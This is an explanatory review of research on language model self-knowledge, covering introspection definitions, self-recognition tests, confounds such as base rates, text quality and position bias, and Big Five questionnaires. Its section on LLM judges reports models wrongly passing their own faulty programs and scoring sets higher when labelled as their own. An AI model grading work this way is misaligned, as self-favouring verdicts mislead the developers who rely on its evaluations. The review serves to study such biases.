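# Confounds that have undermined claims of language model self-knowledge

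## What a claim of self-knowledge has to show

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can answer questions about themselves as readily as any others. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, was high or low. At a low setting, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At a high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding across flood plains "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". Comșa and Shanahan point out that Gemini was not always right. Both of these answers were correct, but anyone who read the two sentences could have given them.

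Researchers have tested whether models can recognise their own writing, predict which questions they will get right, describe their own character, or notice that someone has tampered with their internal workings. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) suggests that such self-knowledge could be useful in practice, because people could ask a model about its beliefs and goals instead of laboriously analysing its internals. Asking is worthwhile only if the answers give the questioner information they could not get as easily elsewhere.

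In each test, a model gives a self-report, meaning a statement or prediction about its own traits, knowledge, behaviour or internal state. The experimenter establishes the ground truth separately. Binder and colleagues, for example, asked a model whether its reply to a given prompt would be an even or an odd number, then ran that prompt in a separate conversation to check. If the self-reports match the truth more often than expected by chance over many items, the experimenter infers that the model drew on some information about itself.

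Beating chance is weak evidence of self-knowledge. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80 per cent of the time, it can score 80 per cent at predicting whether its own continuations will be even or odd by always answering "even". Binder and colleagues therefore counted a score as a failure unless it beat the score from always giving the most common answer. But a base rate like this is only one confound, meaning a factor other than self-knowledge that would produce the same score.

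### Answers that need no access

We can write the true answer to a test item as y = f(x, θ), where x is the input (the question and any accompanying text) and θ is the model's trained parameters. In the elephant case, θ also includes the settings of the run. To claim self-knowledge is to claim that the self-report matches y because the process that produced it drew on θ. But if some rule g(x), which does not use θ, agrees with y on most items, a model could score well by applying g alone. In the elephant case, g is a judgement of how odd the sentence sounds.

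For any single model, θ is fixed, so y trivially depends on x alone, and someone with a copy of the model could run it to get the answer. A claim of self-knowledge therefore depends on whether an outsider who lacks θ can find a rule that predicts y from x.

Such a rule may also use facts about AI in general. Suppose nine chatbots in ten would decline a certain request. A model that predicts it will decline, because chatbots do, will usually be right. Its own parameters determine whether it declines, but they differ so little from other models' here that the average is nearly as good a guide. *Looking Inward* tested models trained to predict their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) examined models' verbal descriptions of themselves, and attributed them to "a generic prior in first-person clothing" after finding that they fitted other models about as well as the model that gave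 them.

Access is measured by the margin A(self) − A(outside), where A(self) is the accuracy of the model's self-reports and A(outside) is the accuracy of the best outside predictor. An outside predictor is any person, model or classifier that answers the same questions without access to the tested model's internals. If the model and the best outsider both score 90 per cent, there is no evidence of access, but a score of 60 per cent against the outsider's 50 is some evidence if the sample is large enough.

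Binder and colleagues use example sentences to show that whether a true statement counts as self-knowledge depends largely on where it came from. Many models would work out that "the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6", so the statement isn't evidence of self-knowledge, even if it resembles a model's prediction of its own output. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" is true when GPT-4o says it, but most likely comes from its training data or its prompt. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" might be self-knowledge if the model's training included no negative feedback on multiplication. If training included a lot of it, another model could draw the same conclusion from the same feedback.

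### Privileged access and mere causation

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, define privileged access by comparing a model with an outsider. A model has privileged access to a fact about its internal states if it gets that fact by a process more reliable than any that a third party with no special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. The process need not be perfect. The definition limits computation because an outsider with unlimited resources could recover almost anything about a model. It rules out special knowledge presumably to exclude someone who has a copy of the weights and simply runs the model. Song and colleagues would also allow an exemption for trivial internals, such as a shortcut by which a model reads off the value of one neuron.

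Comșa and Shanahan require less. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. The elephant case meets this standard because the temperature shapes the sentence and the model reaches the right answer by reasoning about the sentence. The standard does exclude Gemini's description of its creative process after writing a poem. Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan attribute this claim to imitation of human writers, with no relevant link to anything inside the model.

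Song and colleagues reply with an analogy. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes her, shows her the reading and asks whether she has a fever. She answers correctly, and her bodily state caused the answer, yet nobody would say that she had introspected. Comșa and Shanahan could be defended on the grounds that some philosophers think people learn about their own minds in much the same way as they learn about other people's, and that the model could reason about the sentence in a monologue hidden from users. Song and colleagues answer that hiding the reasoning changes little, because a third party could still prompt the model for a sentence and judge the model's temperature from it. Their own experiments on sampling temperature support this answer, since they found no advantage for self-report.

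This dispute is partly about definitions. The stricter definition is the right one for deciding whether a self-report adds anything to what an outside evaluator could say, and "privileged access" has that meaning from here on. Privileged access may still not be enough for introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call it necessary but not sufficient, and *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) likewise requires that a report represent an internal change and not merely result from it.

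### How people did against observers

Psychologists encountered the same problem with human subjects. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had 81 students memorise word pairs, some of which were chosen to influence later answers. A student who had learned "ocean-moon" was expected to be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, these pairs doubled the rate of the target words from 10 to 20 per cent. Yet when asked to explain their answers, the students almost never mentioned the pairs. They said that Tide is the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

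Nisbett and Wilson then described the study to people who had not taken part and asked them to estimate how likely each pair was to affect each answer. These observers' estimates correlated with the students' own accounts, and both correlated slightly negatively with the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that the two groups used the same common-sense theories about what causes what. The students' reports felt like introspection, but an outsider could have supplied everything in them.

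Nisbett and a colleague, Bellows, ran a further experiment that compared accurate and inaccurate self-reports. Women read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters varied five factors, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how much each factor had influenced each rating. Observers who saw only a one-line summary of each factor answered the same questions. In the correlations below, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

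| Rating | Subjects' reports and true effects | Subjects' reports and observers' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

On intelligence, the observers' estimates correlated .98 with the true effects, and the subjects were equally accurate. That accuracy would be enough for many purposes, but the observers' success shows that the reports could be produced without introspective access. It doesn't rule out that the subjects had such access, because they had almost no room to do better than the observers.

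On liking, subjects and observers tied at low accuracy. Inside knowledge could have made the subjects much more accurate but did not, so whatever access they had failed to reach their reports. However, two groups can also tie at low accuracy because the question confuses everyone or because the ground truth is mostly noise. The agreement of .89 between subjects and observers is evidence against random answering, since two groups answering at random would not make the same mistakes, but it does not show that the ground truth is reliable. *Strangers to Themselves* addresses that problem by excluding any measure whose target is unreliable. An informative test therefore needs items whose ground truth is well measured and on which outsiders do poorly. If the tested model does well on those items, the result is hard to explain without access.

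Nisbett and Wilson's standard for self-knowledge in people applies directly to language models. Psychologists had equated awareness with a correct verbal report, but Nisbett and Wilson proposed requiring a report more accurate than the one observers give from a general description of the situation. They also asked for "causal theory controls". If a stockbroker says how heavily he weighs a company's earnings, the researcher should check whether his account of how a neighbouring stockbroker weighs them predicts his own choices equally well.

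They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they grant that their studies do not show that people could never be accurate. The correlations in the job-applicant study compare group averages over only five factors, and averaging hides anything an individual reader knew about her own case. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that similarity between observers and subjects is a confounded test of lack of access. This objection weakens the case that people have no access. It is much less help to someone claiming that access exists, because if subjects do no better than observers, the comparison does not support that claim, whatever the reason for the result.

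### Observers for a machine

With a language model, the observer can be another program, and the experimenter can look inside the subject. A model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers that rework them. The numbers the model computes in these layers are called activations, or hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a label from the activations, such as whether a sentence describes a wrongful act. Researchers can also train a probe on the representations of the input before any layer has processed them. Singh and colleagues use such probes as outside predictors to check whether the input alone is enough to predict the answers.

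After the last layer the model has a raw score, or logit, for every possible next piece of text. A standard formula converts the logits z into probabilities, with T for the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If two candidates have logits of 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of about 98 per cent at a temperature of 0.5 and about 73 per cent at a temperature of 2. Temperature is applied only at this final step. The only evidence of it later available to the model is the text it has already produced, which a reader can also see.

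Some experiments record the logit difference, which is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", instead of the written answer. If it rises from −4 to −1, the probability of "yes" (counting only those two answers) rises from about 2 to about 27 per cent. If the model always outputs its top-scoring answer, the written answer would be "no" both times, so the logit difference can reveal a shift that the written answers don't.

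Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, which changes θ. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models on 30,000 examples to predict their own behaviour, because without that training the models did about as well as guessing the most common answer. They count a fact as introspective only if a second, stronger model fails to report it even with the first model's training data. They could not in practice give the second model all of that data, so they fine-tuned it on records of the first model's behaviour instead.

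Comparing a model with a poor outside predictor makes any self-prediction look privileged. A different language model of similar ability (a peer model) is a stricter comparison than a random guesser, and a close relative of the tested model is stricter still. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites earlier work on judgements about language in which similarity between models largely explained an apparent advantage for self-report.

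### Refuted, narrowed or unproven

A re-examination refutes a claim of self-knowledge when it shows that the self-report is false, or that it tracks something other than the state it is supposed to describe, in a case where the two differ. For example, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some may have denied it to avoid looking foolish, but because the stockings were identical, no reason based on quality could have been correct.

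Binder and colleagues reported that their own claim holds for fewer cases than it first seemed to cover. Their models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did on simple tasks, but struggled when the prediction required reasoning over a long output such as a story, and the training did not carry over to related tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, similarly concludes that privileged access in general is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

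The remaining outcome is that the claim is unproven, which is easy to mistake for refuted. A claim is unproven when a simpler explanation predicts the same score as self-knowledge, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them. Singh and colleagues re-tested whether models can detect interference with their activations. They concluded that success in the original design is not evidence of introspection, but expressly declined to conclude that the models lack it. A claim is generally also unproven when an outside predictor matches the model's score. Supporting or refuting such a claim requires a test in which self-knowledge and the simpler explanation predict different answers.

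## Base rates and text quality in tests of self-recognition

Self-recognition is a model's ability to identify text it wrote. A chatbot keeps no record of what it has written in other conversations, so if it can still pick out its own paragraph from among paragraphs by other models, it seems to have some information about how it writes. In some tests, experimenters show the model one text and ask whether it wrote it. In others, they show it several texts and ask which one it wrote. The ground truth is unusually reliable because the experimenters know which model produced each text, but the scores are harder to interpret. A model can score well on the single-text question by always giving the same answer, and a model that writes well can score well at choosing between texts by picking the best one.

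### One text, yes or no

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 235B, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, on topics such as renewable energy and remote work. Every model then read all 1,000 texts of each length and said whether it had written each one.

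The models mostly answered "no" when asked whether they had written a text. Because ten models were equally represented as authors, 900 of the 1,000 texts were by another model, and a model that always answered "no" would be right 90 per cent of the time without recognising anything. Bai and colleagues therefore used 90 per cent as the baseline. The best models only matched it, and mean accuracy was 82.1 per cent on the short texts and 72.3 per cent on the long ones.

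Two other measures expose the always-"no" strategy. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: how many of its own texts the model claims, and how many of the others' texts it disowns. A model that always says "no" gets 0 per cent on its own texts and 100 per cent on the rest, which averages to 50, the same as tossing a coin. F1 ignores correctly disowned texts altogether. It combines recall R (the share of its own texts that the model claims) with precision P (the share of its claims that are correct):

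F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that never claims a text as its own has a recall of zero and, by convention, an F1 of zero. The table shows all three measures for hypothetical models, each reading 100 of its own texts and 900 by others.

| Imaginary model | Own texts claimed | Others' texts claimed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 90% | 50% | 0% |
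| Always "yes" | 100 | 900 | 10% | 50% | 18% |
| Coin toss | 50 | 450 | 50% | 50% | 17% |
| Partial recognition | 60 | 270 | 69% | 65% | 28% |

Bai and colleagues found an F1 below 30 per cent for every model. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never claimed to have written a text. GLM claimed nearly half of all texts, and Claude and Gemini also claimed many that other models had written. These three had higher F1 scores because they claimed so many texts. A model that always answered "yes" would score 18 per cent without recognising any of its own writing.

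A change in one model's default answer may also explain most of the fall in accuracy on longer texts. The lowest score on the 500-word texts was 11.4 per cent, close to what a model gets by always saying "yes". This was presumably Gemini's score, since Gemini was the only model that mostly answered "yes" at that length. If Gemini's accuracy was near 90 per cent on the short texts, its switch from mostly "no" to mostly "yes" would alone have lowered the ten-model mean by almost eight points, out of a total fall of about ten.

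However, the bottom row of the table is a problem for the paper's conclusion that models are incapable of self-recognition. The imaginary model in that row does distinguish its own texts from others', since it labels 60 per cent of the former and 30 per cent of the latter as its own, yet its accuracy is below 90 per cent and its F1 below 30. A model can therefore score low on both measures and still have some ability to recognise its own texts. Balanced accuracy would distinguish such a model from one with no such ability, but Bai and colleagues do not report it.

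A model with some ability to recognize its own text also has good reason to answer "no". Suppose a text's style makes it five times as likely to have come from the model as from a typical rival. Since only one text in ten is the model's own, the odds that it wrote this one are 5 to 9, or about 36 per cent, so "no" is still the better guess. GPT-5 reasoned similarly about one text, writing that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea".

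Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 whether they had written summaries of news articles, and used the probability of "yes" instead of the written answer. GPT-4 gave a very low probability for every summary, including its own, so its written answers alone would have looked like blanket denial. Yet it was the only one of the three whose probabilities distinguished its own summaries from others' to any useful degree. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 leaned towards "yes" whoever had written the summary.

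Balanced accuracy would miss GPT-4's ability too, because it counts only the final answers. A measure called AUROC would catch it. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen text of the model's own gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text by someone else, so 50 per cent is chance, and a general lean towards "yes" or "no" makes no difference to it. (That kind of lean also causes trouble when researchers ask models about changes to their activations.)

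### Guessing the famous names

Bai and colleagues also gave each model all ten candidates and asked which had written a text. Overall accuracy was between 10 and 11 per cent for both short and long texts, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. The answers heavily favoured GPT and Claude models, which had written 40 per cent of the texts but were named in 94.0 per cent of answers on short texts and 97.7 per cent on long ones. Five of the ten models never named themselves on short texts, and six never did on long ones.

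GPT-4.1 always named itself as the author. If someone had tested it only on its own writing, it would have scored 100 per cent and appeared to have perfect self-recognition. On the full set, a judge that gives the same name every time is right about one text in ten.

Nine of the ten models knew their own names, so ignorance cannot fully explain the results. When Bai and colleagues asked each model "Who are you?" ten times, these nine gave the right family every time. GLM said it was Claude in half of its answers, which may explain some of its strange claims. Telling the models in advance that one of the ten had written the text barely helped.

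The models' written reasoning suggests that they relied on reputation. GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and GLM often described GPT, Claude and Gemini as the top tier and credited good prose to them. In one case GPT-5 attributed a text to Claude, citing a phrase of the form "not merely X but Y". Gemini had written the text, and it used "not merely" more than any other model in the study, while Claude did not have the habit. This reasoning may not reveal what really produced the guesses, because it is a self-report about causes, like the ones Nisbett and Wilson's students got wrong. Whatever produced them, the guesses were concentrated on two families, as one would expect from a belief about which AI companies produce good writing. Anybody could hold that belief without access to a model's internals.

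Bai and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have trained their models to deny authorship to avoid any appearance of self-consciousness. If so, the tests would measure what the models were trained to say, and could miss an underlying ability to recognize their own text.

### Picking the best answer

The base-rate problem disappears when a model has to pick its own text from a pair, since guessing then scores 50 per cent. Text quality then becomes the main confound.

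Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, based their test on the security questions companies use to identify customers. They asked ten models, including Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, to write 500 questions each whose answers would help a model tell its own replies from another's. They sampled 300 questions from each model and had all ten models answer them without being told what the questions were for. They removed answers in which a model named itself or its maker. They then showed each model a question with two, three or five answers, always including its own, and asked which one it had most likely written. They varied the order of the answers and collected over 45,000 choices from each model.

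Some models beat chance overall, but the results for individual pairings suggest that this was not self-recognition. When Claude 3 Opus had to choose between its own answer and GPT-3.5's, it chose its own about 88 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5, given the same kind of choice, chose its own only about 30 per cent of the time.

| | Opus chooses its own | GPT-3.5 chooses its own |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction if both recognise their own answers | Above 50% | Above 50% |
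| Prediction if neither can tell the answers apart | 50% | 50% |
| Prediction if both pick the better answer, usually Opus's | Above 50% | Below 50% |
| Result | 88% | 30% |

GPT-3.5's result is more informative. A model that cannot recognise its own writing should score about 50 per cent. To score 30 per cent, it has to tell the two answers apart and then favour the wrong one. Across the panel, models tended to choose the stronger model's answer, whether or not it was their own. The resulting order resembled public rankings of model ability, except for GPT-4.

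One of the security questions shows that the best answer may not be the model's own. It asked how many times the letter "e" occurs in "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". GPT-4 correctly answered three, while Claude 3 Haiku answered eight. If Haiku later has to choose between these answers, counts correctly this time and picks the better one, it will choose GPT-4's answer instead of its own.

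Davidson and colleagues describe such choices with a simple model. Each answer gets a score made up of a fixed value plus random noise, and the model under test picks the answer with the higher score. If the fixed value of its own answer exceeds the rival's by δ, the probability that it picks its own is

P(own) = Φ(δ/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By this formula, Opus's 88 per cent corresponds to a δ of about 1.7 and GPT-3.5's 30 per cent to about −0.7. As a measure of how well GPT-3.5 recognises itself, a negative number makes little sense. As a difference in quality it makes perfect sense, because both models then put Opus's answers ahead.

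The two gaps differ in size, however. If both models had ranked answers on one shared scale with equal noise, GPT-3.5 would have chosen its own answer 12 per cent of the time, not 30. GPT-3.5 may be a noisier judge, which would pull its score towards 50. It may also have different preferences, or slightly favour its own work. A shared view of quality accounts for the direction of the results, but these two figures cannot rule out other causes.

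To test the quality explanation, Davidson and colleagues gave the models the same questions and answers but asked which answer they preferred, without mentioning authorship. Some individual results became stronger, but the overall pattern stayed the same. This is ambiguous for the strong models, which might prefer an answer because they recognise it. It is much less ambiguous for the weak models, because they chose other models' answers whether asked about authorship or preference, and recognising their own writing would not make them do that.

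In a further experiment, the researchers hid the questions and showed models pairs of answers to different questions. Many models' choices moved towards 50 per cent. The quality explanation predicts this, because it is hard to compare the quality of a poem with that of a sum. A model that could recognise its own style should have been less affected. Davidson and colleagues still call their explanation a conjecture, because they had no independent measure of the answers' quality.

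Some models recognised their own answers to a few security questions more than 90 per cent of the time. These successes often depended on visible habits. Llama 3 70B often opened by complimenting the user or expressing excitement, and Opus often began with a mild refusal before answering anyway. With answers limited to 100 words, Opus picked its own 82 per cent of the time when the answer had such an opening and 62 per cent when it had neither such an opening nor a refusal. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 80 and 67 per cent. An outside reader who knew these habits could use them just as well. Both models still scored above chance on answers without these habits, but they wrote answers that others tended to prefer, so answer quality could explain those scores.

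### What position and length do

The order of the answers also affects which one a model chooses, as it does in questionnaires. In Davidson and colleagues' experiments, Opus leaned towards the last answer and Llama 3 8B strongly towards the first. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no position bias between two answers but favoured later positions when there were three or five. Panickssery and colleagues found that swapping the order of two summaries changed which one GPT-4 chose in 25 per cent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58 per cent and Llama 2 in 89 per cent.

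The usual remedy for position bias is to show each pair in both orders and average the results. This stops a model that always chooses the first answer from scoring well just because its own happened to come first, but it does not recover what the model would have chosen without the bias. Suppose a model's own answer has an advantage of δ = 1 in the scoring model above, so that without position bias it would choose its own 76 per cent of the time. If whichever answer comes first also gets a bonus of 3, the model picks its own almost always when it comes first and about 8 per cent of the time when it comes second, for an average of 54 per cent. A strong position bias can thus make real recognition look like guessing, and it can hide a quality preference in the same way.

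Davidson and colleagues found that the position biases grew as the two answers got longer. Accuracy also changed with length, but differently for each model. Gemini, for example, usually picked other models' answers but beat chance within a middle range of combined lengths. Limiting every answer to 100 or 250 words left the overall pattern in place but changed individual scores. The Llama models did better on short answers, while Claude Haiku and Sonnet did better on longer ones. The ranking of models on self-recognition could therefore depend on the answer length used in the test.

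### Does recognition cause self-preference?

Developers often use language models to grade the output of other models, and a grader that favours its own work (self-preference) would distort the results. Panickssery and colleagues asked whether models favour their own texts because they recognise them. Davidson and colleagues offered the reverse explanation, that models label texts as their own because they rate them highly.

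In one study, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections that already included human-written summaries. Asked to choose between its own summary and one by another model or a human, GPT-4 was right 73.5 per cent of the time, and all three models did better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. However, Llama 2 could distinguish its work only from the human summaries, and GPT-3.5 struggled against GPT-4, as one would expect if they were picking the better text. But GPT-4 found Llama 2's summaries no easier to tell from its own than GPT-3.5's, which fits that explanation less well because Llama 2 was, by most accounts, the weaker writer.

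In their main experiment, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to change how well the models recognised their own summaries. They trained each model on summaries of 500 articles, each paired with a summary from another source, and accuracy rose above 90 per cent. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with accuracy, and the effects of training on one collection of articles carried over to the other.

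The researchers then tested whether the models preferred their own summaries because fine-tuning had improved their writing. When evaluators compared summaries from the fine-tuned and original models, they favoured the fine-tuned models' summaries only 46 per cent of the time, excluding runs in which fine-tuning had ruined the output. To test whether any fine-tuning would have had the same effect, the researchers trained further models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and others to always answer "1" or to answer at random. These models fell on the same line as the rest.

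This last result is weaker support than it may seem. A model that has learned to pick the longer summary might do so whether it is asked which summary it wrote or which is better. It would then score the same on recognition and preference, and would sit exactly on a straight line through the data without recognising anything. The two answers would move together if a single rule produced both, or if recognition caused preference. Panickssery and colleagues describe their causal evidence as initial and acknowledge that they did not control for the quality of the summaries. They also argue, fairly, that if a model recognises its work by its wordiness, then wordiness is part of how recognition operates and should not count as a rival explanation. That defends recognition as an ability, but it does not support privileged access, since anyone reading the summaries could use the same cue.

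Their best evidence against a pure quality explanation is that the rates at which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred their own summaries added up to more than 100 per cent, as they did for every pair of models. If both models had chosen the better of their two summaries by the same standard, the rates would have added up to exactly 100 per cent. On at least some articles, then, both models must have preferred their own summary, and they cannot both have been right. The excess could come from self-recognition, but a model trained to write in a certain way may also simply prefer that style, without any idea of who wrote the text.

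Davidson and colleagues found no general self-preference in their own data and suggested that the summarisation task, the short texts or the smaller set of models might explain the disagreement. Later reviews also describe mixed results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Laine and co-workers in which some models clearly beat chance at recognising their earlier text and others did not.

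### Judges with better controls

Two studies from 2026 control more carefully for quality and reach different results. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, 30 times over. The same models then rated the sets on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence, without being told which model had chosen each set. The models' choices were distinctive enough that a judge could in principle have recognised its own, since a simple classifier identified the source of a set 50.7 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance.

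Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets a higher average mark than others'. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets among the best. To separate favouritism from merit, Chae and colleagues fitted a statistical model of roughly this form:

score = average + self-effect + severity of the judge + quality of the selector + differences between sets

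With all ten judges included, the self-effect was still 0.18 points and statistically significant. It fell to 0.003 when the researchers dropped Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, two judges that gave almost everything one of two adjacent marks. Because dropping data after seeing it is open to suspicion, they also ran an analysis that kept all ten judges but allowed the self-effect to differ between them. They again found no significant average effect. The judges showed no consistent tendency as a group, but they differed too widely to conclude that each one was impartial.

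The researchers then told the judges who had supposedly made each selection. Calling a set "your own selection" rather than the work of "another language model" raised its score by 0.43 points on average, while the true source had no significant effect. Two years earlier, Panickssery and colleagues had found some evidence of the same effect. On one of their two collections, swapping the labels on the summaries reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Judges do tend to treat a text differently when told it is their own, but there was little sign in this task that they recognized their own selections without a label.

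*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found self-preference even when judgments could be checked objectively. Twelve models wrote computer programs and then judged whether the programs would pass particular tests. The researchers ran the programs to find the correct answers. For each judge, they calculated the share of failed tests that the judge wrongly said the program had passed. They divided this rate for the judge's own programs by the rate for programs from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

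Most judges had ratios above 1. GPT-5's was about 20, but 97 per cent of its verdicts were correct, so this is a ratio between two small error rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.78 and Qwen3 235B's was 0.83. A strong model's failures might be harder to spot than a weak one's, which would inflate the ratio even without bias. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped programs by how well all twelve judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the groups where it had failures to judge. In another part of the study, which used medical answers, they compared GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 using only criteria that both had failed. GPT-5 was still 1.46 times as likely to pass its own answer, although a vote among five models determined which verdicts counted as correct.

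These controls account for general difficulty but not for blind spots. If GPT-5 misreads a programming problem when it writes a solution, it may make the same mistake when it judges that solution. It will then pass its own faulty program more often than other judges do, and more often than it passes programs with faults it can detect. This can happen even if GPT-5 cannot tell who wrote the program. Its ratio was also high, about 12, for programs by the related model GPT-oss-120B, which may well share some of its blind spots.

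Pombal and colleagues also found that the bias grew with the length of the output on both the programs and the medical answers, possibly because longer outputs are harder to check. Familiarity, measured by perplexity, explained little of the bias. Perplexity is low when a model predicts a text well, and the ratio was still 1.48 among the most predictable programs. Recognition made a bigger difference. The researchers asked nine of the judges whether they had written each program. Among the judges' own programs, the ratio was 1.88 for those they said they had written and 0.72 for those they said they had not.

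That is the strongest recent evidence for a link between recognition and self-preference, but the quality explanation can account for it too. If a judge claims programs that look correct to it, as Davidson and colleagues' results suggest, then it will also claim the faulty programs that it wrongly passes. Programs by other models that a judge mistakenly claims would help to distinguish the two explanations. If both the claim and the lenient verdict come from the program looking correct, then among programs the judge finds equally convincing, it should be no more lenient toward the ones it claims. If believing itself to be the author makes the judge lenient, it should be more lenient toward those programs, as Chae and colleagues' results with false labels suggest it might.

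### Recognition in the activations

*From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes work by Ackerman and Panickssery, who looked for self-recognition inside Llama 3 8B. They found that the chat version succeeded at several self-recognition tasks, while the base version, which lacks the chat training, did poorly. They also isolated a direction in the chat model's activations that controls its answer. Pushing the activations along this direction made the model claim texts it had not written, and pushing them the opposite way made it disown texts. The direction therefore affects what the model says about authorship, but it is less clear what normally activates it. A cue in the text that any reader could see might be enough.

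*LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) tests self-recognition with probes instead of the models' own answers. Its experimenters had models summarise news articles and trained probes to tell each model's summaries from human-written ones. They report a strong signal even in very short summaries. This does not show that a model uses the signal when asked who wrote a text. Comparison with human writers is also an easy test. In Panickssery and colleagues' study, Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. A probe could pass the same test by detecting machine-written text in general.

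## How prompts, general beliefs about AI and fine-tuning shape self-described traits

Experimenters know who wrote a text, but to check a claim like "I am cautious", they have to measure what the model does in many situations and decide which behaviour counts as caution. Many studies of AI "personality" skip this step and give the model a questionnaire written for people. Most of these questionnaires cover the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and distress). The model rates how accurately statements such as "I am the life of the party" describe it, and gets a score from 1 to 5 on each trait.

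### When a preference for option A looks like a trait

Suppose a model ignores the statements and picks option A 60 per cent of the time and each of the other four options 10 per cent of the time. If A means "very accurate" and earns 5 points, the model's average on extraversion is 0.6 × 5 + 0.1 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 4.0, and it looks outgoing. If the experimenter reverses the options, A means "very inaccurate" and earns 1 point. The model still picks A just as often, but its average falls to 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 2.0, and it looks withdrawn. A second model that picks "very accurate" 60 per cent of the time, wherever it appears, scores the same in both orders.

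| Imaginary model | "Very accurate" is A | "Very accurate" is E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the letter A | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Prefers "very accurate" | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Averaging over both orders puts the first model at the midpoint of the scale, so its apparent trait disappears.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, looked for this habit in 43 models, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and GPT-4. They took 25 questions from a US census survey, on matters such as sex, income and health insurance, and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter. For a question with k options, they defined

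A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

where P(A) is the average probability of the letter A when the answers appear in every possible order. The first imaginary model has an A-bias of 0.4 and the second has none. All the real models had a substantial A-bias, and it was about as strong in models with instruction training as in those without (base models).

When the researchers averaged over answer orders, the base models split their probability almost evenly between the options, whatever the question. Nearly all of their apparent opinions had come from the options' labels and order. Instruction-trained models kept some preferences, but even GPT-4's answers were closer to an even split than to the census on 19 of the 25 questions.

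This suggests a simpler explanation for Santurkar and colleagues' earlier finding that base models best matched the opinions of moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people on low incomes. Those groups' answers were closest to an even split, so a model answering at random would also have matched them best.

A model has no sex or health insurance, so census questions test the method of asking rather than the model's self-knowledge. In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) found that scores on a 300-item Big Five questionnaire also depended on how the questions were asked. They gave it to ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models using three wordings published by other research groups. The first had lettered options, the second had numbered options, and the third asked only for a number from 1 to 5. ChatGPT's extraversion score was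 4.57 with the first wording, 3.22 with the second and 2.47 with the third. Reversing the scale in the third wording raised it to 3.60. The same reversal raised Llama 2 7B's neuroticism score from 2.43 to 4.55.

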